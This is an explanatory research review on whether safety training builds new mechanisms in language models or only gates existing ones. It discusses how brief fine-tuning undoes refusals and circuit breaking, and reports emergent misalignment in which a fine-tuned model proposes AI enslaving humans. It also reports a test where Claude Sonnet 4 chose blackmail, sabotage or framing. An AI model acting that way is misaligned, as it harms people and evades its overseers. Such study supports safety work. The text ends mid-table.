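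The main directions of the alignment update affected both mathematical skill and harmfulness. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a mix of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers. This raised its mathematics accuracy from 47 to 60 percent and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then kept only the part of the change that lay along half of the possible directions. Keeping the main directions preserved more of both increases (55 percent accuracy and 1.80 harmfulness) than keeping random ones (52 percent and 1.68). Removing the main directions also reduced both, so the researchers couldn't filter out the harm and keep the mathematics.

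A direct comparison of the updates gave a similar result. The main directions of the updates from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

That need not contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs. This selectivity lies in the $v_i$, which determine the inputs that $\Delta W$ responds to, whereas the projections used by Ponkshe and colleagues keep or remove output directions, the $u_i$. Suppose safety training adds $u\,(v_{\text{harm}} \cdot x)$ to a layer's output, and mathematics training adds $u\,(v_{\text{maths}} \cdot x)$. The two updates respond to unrelated inputs, but the projection method would find complete overlap because their output directions are identical.

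The researchers also compared activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts shared many high-variance directions. This is compatible with a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found, because two sets of prompts can vary along the same fifty directions and still differ in their average position along one of them. The results are good evidence against a large, separate region for safety and make simple filtering an unpromising defence, but they don't rule out a small detector.

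### Few changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same. The figure was 81.4 percent for one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

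When the researchers repeated a DPO run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model matched or beat the first run's model on every test they tried, and 94 percent of the two models' weights were identical. Most weights seemed to stay unchanged mainly because the models trained on text they were already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left about 90 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged. Adding a KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

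Later papers dispute whether the small number of changed weights means that preference training only makes small adjustments to a finished network. Training software usually stores each weight in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, but that rounding hides nearly all of the resulting changes. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after around 26 steps in the same direction.

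In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a method that allows for this rounding. Reinforcement learning still left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised training. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite other work in which it mostly disappeared once the weights were stored more precisely. So the sparsity doesn't show that most weights needed no change. But the network computes with the rounded weights, so any change in its behaviour must come from the weights whose stored values changed.

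Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tended to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and that it rotated those directions far less than supervised training did, leaving them almost unchanged. Two models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO, showed the same pattern as those trained by reinforcement learning. This fits the finding that safety updates write into directions the old weights hardly used, and gives reason to doubt that preference training simply strengthens a layer's main existing outputs.

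Findings differ on where the changes fall and how much they vary between runs. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over the layers, and two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes fall in the middle layers and that different reinforcement learning runs take different routes through weight space. Most of the models in these studies learned mathematics or coding, so none of this is direct evidence about refusals.

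Even if the counts are right, they are a poor measure of how much of the computation changed. Five percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, more than GPT-2 medium has in total. A sparse change can also be complex. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, changing only the diagonal alters 0.02 percent of the entries but can affect all 4,096 output directions. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had more than 99 percent of the highest possible rank. A rank-one update can change every entry in the matrix, yet it shifts the output along only one direction.

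Small changes to many weights can also add up to a detector for one kind of input. Suppose a neuron takes 1,000 input values, each either 1 or −1, and has 1,000 weights of about 0.03 in size, some positive and some negative. For most inputs, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the neuron's total is typically about 1 in size. If every weight then changes by 0.001, with signs chosen to match one particular input, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is about 0.999. Yet the total for that input shifts by $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, as much as its usual size. For an unrelated input, the changes mostly cancel and the total moves by about 0.03.

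Which weights change also depends on how the network stores its computation. Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of some layers in a Qwen3 model without changing what the network computed, then trained it again. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the weights changed in the original run and those changed in the new one fell to chance level, while it stayed high in the other layers.

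## What the ease of undoing safety training shows

A little further training can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests again. In one chat model that Qi and colleagues studied, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent after six training steps. Many researchers have concluded from results like this that safety training leaves in place the computation that produces harmful answers.

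To answer a harmful request competently, a model needs knowledge and skill that it acquires over billions or trillions of tokens. Six steps of extra training can't supply them, so the model must have had them all along, and the extra training only let it use them again.

But to give a harmful answer, a model must also answer instead of refusing, and six steps might be enough to teach that from scratch. The judge in this experiment, GPT-4, rated whether answers were safe and didn't check whether the instructions would work, so some of the rise could come only from the model refusing less often. To conclude that the knowledge survived, we need to know how long a model without that knowledge would take to learn it.

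### How fast would a new learner be?

Suppose a safety-trained model takes $T_{\text{old}}$ steps to regain a behaviour, and a similar model that never had the behaviour takes $T_{\text{new}}$ steps to reach the same score. The saving is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}}.$$

If the first model takes 50 steps and the second takes 1,000, the first needs 95 percent fewer steps, so most of what the behaviour requires must have survived safety training. If the second takes only 60, the reduction is 17 percent. The first model still relearns the behaviour in 50 steps, but nearly all of that speed comes from general ability.

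Lee and colleagues made this comparison in their Korean experiment, where the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a copy that started from random weights. The models had 100 million parameters, and the bilingual one had trained on a billion tokens in each language. The researchers ran a similar test in arithmetic. One model learned all four operations. A second, the "oracle," learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division problems. As in the Korean test, two student models then learned to copy the oracle, one starting from the first model's weights and the other from random weights.

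The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on the missing skill for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared the models at whichever rate restored the most of it. As with Korean, the student with the old weights relearned quickly, while the student with random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

Real developers don't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill with three standard unlearning methods. These train a model to do badly on chosen material while keeping its other abilities. They then trained a network with random weights to copy each suppressed model, a process called distillation. The copies relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. Distillation trains the copy to match the original's outputs, so a skill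 that never affects those outputs is mostly lost.

They also tried starting the copy from damaged versions of the suppressed model's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40 percent of its old value and gains a small random amount. The more the researchers damaged the weights, the more slowly the repaired model relearned. For Korean, the protection grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, while for arithmetic it became meaningful only at about 0.55. This gradual effect suggests that the suppressed skill was spread widely through the weights, since one small surviving component would more likely have failed all at once.

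### Models that never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison at a larger scale, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might contain hazardous biology, and the strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed topics.

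The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as models resisted when researchers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after pretraining. In earlier work, researchers had consistently undone such suppression within several hundred steps.

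Circuit breaking suppresses knowledge after pretraining by training a model to scramble its activations whenever it processes hazardous material. In an even more telling test, further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topics quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, and the model's scores on those topics recovered. The same training didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken model could hardly have learned the hazardous biology from these articles, so it must have kept that knowledge.

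These experiments measured knowledge with quiz questions, which models can sometimes answer by guesswork. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but one of their attacks still worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions and failed on a version without listed choices. The models were also weak for their size and had no instruction training. Even so, the gap between several hundred steps and 10,000 is too large for guesswork to explain.

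### Knowledge and willingness

In both experiments, researchers tried to remove abilities. Refusal training mostly doesn't try to remove knowledge, so the knowledge is even more likely to survive.

A model's willingness to comply with harmful requests is harder to assess this way. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another team, which had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the pretraining data. Variants of a filtered model were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model that has learned to follow instructions in general may need very little training to follow harmful ones.

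If they are right, a quick return to compliance is weak evidence that safety training preserved a specific path for complying with harmful requests, because a model that had never complied with one might learn to almost as quickly. Detailed and correct harmful answers are much better evidence, because models that never learned the content take a long time to learn it.

The filtered models also show that a model can lack facts and still have the ability to use them. When the researchers put a passage containing the missing information into the prompt, the models could answer questions about it.

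### A pull towards pretraining

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. A model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, for example, may comply with more harmful requests than before, even though the new data contained nothing harmful.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. They prove that when a model trained on a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset is then trained on a little new data, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data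 worsens about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

However, the theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once. Developers instead train on one dataset after another, and the order affects what a model retains. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation of their work.

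Their results are suggestive but have other possible explanations. In one experiment, they saved a model after each third of a fine-tuning run, then trained earlier versions to copy the responses of later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions to copy earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although on safety data the difference ranged from 0.3 to 17 percent. But a later version has already passed through the earlier state, which may make that state easier to return to. The earlier responses may also have been easier to predict.

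In another experiment, the researchers trained models on different amounts of safe responses, then on a smaller amount of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but became less safe than the others after the unsafe training. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the models were returning to a resting point. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. That fits elasticity, but larger and better-trained models may also learn any new behaviour faster. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to measure how quickly the same models learned something unrelated to their pretraining.

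### How a harmless task can bend towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the datasets. They assume that a model's safety is very sensitive to changes in its weights along a few directions. Fine-tuning on a harmless task may at first push the weights in quite different directions, but the push changes as the weights move and can later turn towards the sensitive ones.

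A network with two weights is enough to show how. Let $x$ be a weight that matters for the new task and $s$ one that matters for safety, both starting at zero. Suppose the new task's loss is

$$L = -x - c\,x\,s,$$

where $c$ is a positive number that couples the two weights, and any movement of $s$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$ in safety. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

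$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + c\,s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = c\,x.$$

At the start, $x = 0$, so training doesn't move the safety weight at all. But $x$ soon grows roughly in line with the training time $t$, and once $x$ is positive, raising $s$ helps the task too. In early training $s$ is therefore about $ct^2/2$, and

$$\text{loss of safety} \approx \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. If the task had pushed directly on $s$ from the beginning, $s$ would have grown in proportion to $t$, and doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only four. Because the damage is tiny at first and then rises steeply, safety can seem to collapse suddenly after a period of no change.

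Springer and colleagues prove a general version: early in training, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\gamma$ measures the coupling. If they are right, finding the sensitive directions once and keeping the first updates away from them isn't enough. The proof assumes that the model starts at its best possible level of safety, so any movement along a sensitive direction does harm.

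Their experiments support parts of this account. They found that a model's probabilities for safe responses depended mostly on a few directions in its weights. They also fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and measured how far each update moved the weights along those directions. When training could change all the weights, this measure was higher for most of the datasets that did the most harm. With LoRA, it did not track the harm. These experiments don't test the fourth-power law.

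The results also show that further training doesn't always erode safety training. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. The same training barely changed the Llama model's score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10.

A direction can matter a great deal for safety and also matter for mathematics. Safety can therefore depend on a few sensitive directions even though Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region of weight space for it. Sharing directions in this way would also help to explain why training on mathematics affects refusals.

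### Spillover from shared directions

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study this kind of sharing directly in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They ask when training on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs.

Suppose a model with two weights outputs $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and training raises its output by 1 on the input $(1, 0)$. Gradient descent does this by adding 1 to $\theta_1$ and leaving $\theta_2$ unchanged. The output for $(0, 1)$ then stays the same, but the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ rises by 0.6. The output for $(3, 0)$ rises by 3, even though that input is further from the training example than the other two. Training on one input therefore changes the output for another when both outputs depend on the same weights.

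Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar result for more complicated networks. They compare the directions in which the training examples move the weights with the directions that affect the model's outputs on other inputs. The more these directions overlap, the more the outputs on other inputs must change. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their old values may not prevent this, because any successful edit has to move them some distance along the shared directions. In simulations with a single attention layer, such a penalty reduced how far the weights moved, but the other outputs still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

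The proof covers training on a few examples with small changes in the weights, and its guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. The researchers tested it only on small models and say it needs more study in real language models. The proof also counts every change in output equally, so it would apply just as well to fine-tuning that made a model refuse more. To explain a loss of safety, we also need to know why the change favours compliance. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data show the model answering every request.

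Elasticity, curvature and spillover could all be at work in the same model. None of them depends on whether safety training built a new detector or strengthened an old path, since either could rely on a few easily disturbed weights.

### Lost safety or lost competence?

Some reported losses of safety may be measurement errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should always measure a fine-tuned model's competence along with its safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions.

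Some of the training data consisted of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Models trained on these sometimes answered the unsafe questions with a single letter or word too. An automated judge, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Those ratings wrongly counted the loss of the model's ability to answer properly as a loss of safety.

The measured loss of safety also depended on when the models were tested, and would have been much larger after the first pass through the fine-tuning data than at the end. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes and then less common again. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and one smaller Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. The final versions were usually also the best at their new tasks, so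 developers would be most likely to use them.

The choice of judge can also change the result. One judge in the study scored replies for harmful content, and another scored them for compliance with the request. Their scores didn't agree well, even for models trained on ordinary instructions, which were unlikely to give one-letter replies.

The argument from relearning is convincing only when the retrained model gives coherent answers that contain the knowledge in question. A model that answers a harmful request with the letter "B" has not recovered an old ability. The large collapses in safety that follow deliberately harmful training are less open to this objection, because that training usually shows the model full answers. The weaker effects of harmless training need to be checked case by case.

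### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning undoes refusals by disturbing a particular part of the model, protecting that part should preserve them. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tested this idea. They first found a small set of directions in a chat model's activations that control refusal. They then froze the model's weights and trained small add-on modules that edit the activations as the model runs. If $\delta$ is such an edit and $P$ picks out the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, the method minimises

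$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,\|P\delta\|^2.$$

The modules can change the activations freely in other directions but pay a penalty for changing them along these.

After a small amount of deliberately harmful training with ordinary LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 69 to 75 percent of harmful requests, depending on the test. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 0.9 to 2 percent. RefusalGuard also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems to 67 percent, compared with 76 percent after LoRA.

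LoRA changes the weights and RefusalGuard doesn't, so this comparison alone can't show that the penalty was responsible for preserving refusals. But Asif and Amiri also trained add-on modules without the penalty, and refusals again broke down quickly. Protecting the refusal directions therefore seems to be what preserved them.

This result shows that the same model can lose its refusals almost at once or keep nearly all of them, depending on which changes the training allows. The speed of the loss therefore depends partly on how exposed the refusal mechanism is to further training, and is a poor guide to how much computation the mechanism involves. The method fixes the refusal directions before training begins, which Springer and colleagues' theory suggests could fail as training continues. But their theory concerns weights, while the method restricts activations, and the harmful training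 here was short. The method also offers no protection against someone who has the weights and leaves out the penalty.

### A quick reversal doesn't rule out a new gate

Relearning provides the strongest evidence against reshaping. Models recover detailed knowledge within a few training steps after safety training, while the filtered models needed many more. If safety training had rewritten the computation that produces harmful answers, safety-trained models should also have needed many more steps, so the old path evidently survives.

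Safety training can be easy to undo even if it built something new. Resetting the gains undoes the refusal in the gated toy network as well as in the reweighted one. In the gated network, $g_2 = 1 + k\,d(x)$, where $d$ is the harm detector, and further training only has to lower $k$ from 3 to below 1 to stop the refusals. The detector, which the base network never had, still works after that, but its output no longer raises $g_2$ enough to cause a refusal.

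Something similar may happen in real models, much as the monkeys returned to their old cursor control but kept a memory trace of the new one. Asif and Amiri did find that harmful training changed the refusal directions and also weakened the model's activity along them. But they looked for the new directions in models that had largely stopped refusing, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that directions found in such models are a poor measure of what controls refusal.

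A better test would run the relearning experiment in the other direction. Researchers could undo a model's safety training, teach it to refuse again, and compare the number of training steps with the number the original base model needed. They would also need a control model with the same amount of later training, none of it on safety, because an assistant may learn to refuse faster than a base model for other reasons. If the model whose refusals had been undone still learned much faster than the control, part of what safety training added must have remained after the refusals were gone. Researchers could then look for that part in the base model to find out whether safety training built it or only strengthened it.

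## Whether training selects an existing character or builds a new one

Besides small parts of a model, such as refusal directions, attention heads and neurons, training might also reweight the range of characters that the model can imitate. To predict the next line of a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a base model has to account for what the speaker knows, wants and tends to do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. The idea is older than their paper, which names it and collects the evidence.

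In this account, a base model's prediction is a mixture over characters $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is the probability that character $c$ is speaking in context $x$, and the second is the probability that this character would say $y$. Training that only selects a character changes the first factor, while training that builds one changes the second or adds a character that wasn't in the sum. The formula describes a network's predictions and not its parts, since a real network need not contain a list of characters.

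### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful, including proposals that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

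The mixture formula offers an explanation. In the strictest version that Marks and colleagues discuss, each training example serves as evidence about who is speaking, and fine-tuning on a response $y$ updates the mixture by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the speaker is a careful programmer, a 9 percent chance that they are a careless one and a 1 percent chance that they are a malicious one. These programmers write insecure code 1, 30 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. After one insecure answer, the three probabilities become 20, 60 and 20 percent. After a second, they become 0.6, 49.7 and 49.7 percent. The malicious programmer would also give harmful advice about other things, so training on insecure code affects answers to questions about ruling the world.

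Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the prompts ask for insecure code. The persona account also explains this result. In the example, all three programmers would write insecure code when asked, so writing it is no longer evidence of malice.

But both results could also occur if training builds a new harmful tendency. It may be easier for gradient descent to make a model harmful in general than only when it writes code. And when the user asks for insecure code, the model already gives the insecure answer a high probability, so training has less to change. Comparing the two kinds of training after each has moved the weights the same distance would help distinguish these explanations.

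The Bayesian version also predicts too strong an effect. In the example, each insecure answer triples the odds that the programmer is malicious rather than careless. After 6,000 answers, the malicious programmer should make up almost all of the mixture, yet GPT-4o still answered most of the questions harmlessly. Either the real mixture includes people who write bad code but are otherwise decent, or fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating only loosely.

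Evidence from inside the model favours selection more clearly. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less so. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. There is no obvious reason why a tendency built from scratch would use that feature. Nadaf's experiment on a different model also supports selection, because removing existing character directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment.

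However, OpenAI's search favoured old features because its dictionary was built before the harmful fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues raise the related worry that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. The OpenAI result is good evidence that an old feature contributes a lot to emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing else.

### An Assistant direction in base models

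If training selects the Assistant from among existing characters, some trace of it should exist before that training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under five descriptions of the character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the responses that stayed in role to get a vector for each character.

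Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70 percent of the variation among these vectors. The main direction ran from bards, ghosts and other theatrical figures to evaluators, analysts and consultants, and it ordered the roles similarly in all three models. The models' default responses lay very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant axis" as the average activation for default responses minus the average for the roles.

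To test whether the axis predates assistant training, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times at each strength of the added axis. With the axis added, more completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer described a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

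This is good evidence that the direction already had a related meaning, but it doesn't show what moves a tuned model's activations to the Assistant end of it. Training might have strengthened an existing tendency, or it might have built a detector that recognises a chat and pushes the activations along the old direction. In the toy network's terms, the detector would be a new gate on an old path.

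The axis also explains only part of a model's safety. When Lu and colleagues prompted the models to play characters likely to go along with harmful requests, 65 to 89 percent of the responses were harmful. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end cut this rate considerably, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Instead, the models mostly gave harmless answers. Asked how to disrupt a business that damages the environment, for example, Llama suggested a boycott where it had previously suggested vandalism. So behaving like the Assistant and refusing seem to be partly separate.

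Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon, so distance from the Assistant is not a measure of harmfulness.

Models can also drift along the axis during a conversation. In simulated chats about coding they stayed near the Assistant end, while in chats about emotional problems or the nature of AI they moved away from it. Lu and colleagues countered this by setting a minimum, $\tau$, for the activation's component along the axis $v$:

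$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

For example, suppose $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If the component is 2, the formula adds $3v$ to bring it up to 5. If the component is already above 5, the formula changes nothing. Applying this to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful responses to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of general ability. The weights stayed the same, so the models could already behave more safely than they usually did under those prompts. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but ties it there only loosely.

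### How much of the model is the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and anything that looks like pursuing a goal comes from the characters it simulates. In the strictest form of this view, fine-tuning only reweights paths already in the network. A looser form allows small additions, such as a gate that filters out sexual content whichever character is speaking.

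The router view gives training a larger role because training builds a new mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is honest because he doesn't know about them, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Both versions give the same answers, but a search for signs of a lying character would find nothing in the second.

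The most extreme view, called the "masked shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is that the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant, so it might drop the role in an unfamiliar situation. Marks and colleagues see evidence against strong forms of this view in how tuned models behave outside a chat, where they mostly continue text much as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

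Some exceptions are hard to reconcile with the strictest form of selection. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and give the model a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or ask it for a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's own sentence announcing the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, the tuned model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal odds.

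The user was speaking here, not the Assistant, so the coin's odds shouldn't have changed if training had only made the Assistant a more probable speaker in its own turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. That is a reasonable guess, but if it is right, training changed what other characters say, which is the second factor in the mixture formula.

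A more general criticism is that the theory can accommodate almost any behaviour. When a chatbot refers to "our ancestors" as if it were human, Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for the theory. When one states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or complies with a harmful request because of a string of nonsense characters, they attribute the result to a limited or faulty simulation. Both explanations may be right. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour doesn't count against it, behaviour alone is a weak test of the theory, and the evidence has to come mostly from measurements inside the model.

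### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Selecting a character can't by itself give a model a skill it lacks. The comparable claim about abilities is that post-training mostly brings out what the base model could already do. Researchers have debated this claim most for reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

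$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ include a correct one. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. The measure reflects how reliable a model is when $k$ is small and which problems it can solve at all when $k$ is large.

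The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems. After training, the model is much better at the first but almost never solves the second, which it used to solve occasionally.

| Model | Success on first problem | Success on second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find. The reinforcement-trained model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied showed the same pattern.

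With a large $k$, a model can also succeed by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right 23 percent of the time in 256 attempts and 64 percent of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found that some used sound reasoning. Working programs are also much harder to guess. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it may exaggerate it.

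Longer training has given different results. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model so that the trained model could move further from its starting point. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests it didn't grow at all. The starting model had already been trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

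Marks and colleagues cite later experiments on both sides. In one, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. Reinforcement learning can in principle create abilities, since networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any human.

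However, a model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem. After 256 failures, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A long solution can also be very rare even when each step is common. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95 percent raises the whole proof to 36 percent. Measured by pass@k, this looks like a new ability, even though training only made familiar steps more likely.

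Like Li and Liu's test, pass@k therefore measures what a model can produce in practice and can't show whether the computation changed. It also matters less for safety training than for mathematics, because base models already refuse some harmful requests. The ProRL result is more useful as a warning that short runs of safety training may be a poor guide to much longer ones. Similarly, monkeys produced new activity patterns after several days of practice but not after an hour or two. Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training runs to leave models less like their base models, although they hadn't noticed the persona account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such runs grew substantially.

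### Teaching reasons

Safety training uses examples, but developers need the model to apply what it learns to situations the examples don't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training achieve this. Their main tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional workplaces where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the harmful option in 22 percent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different datasets.

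| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with a harmless choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons for the choice | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

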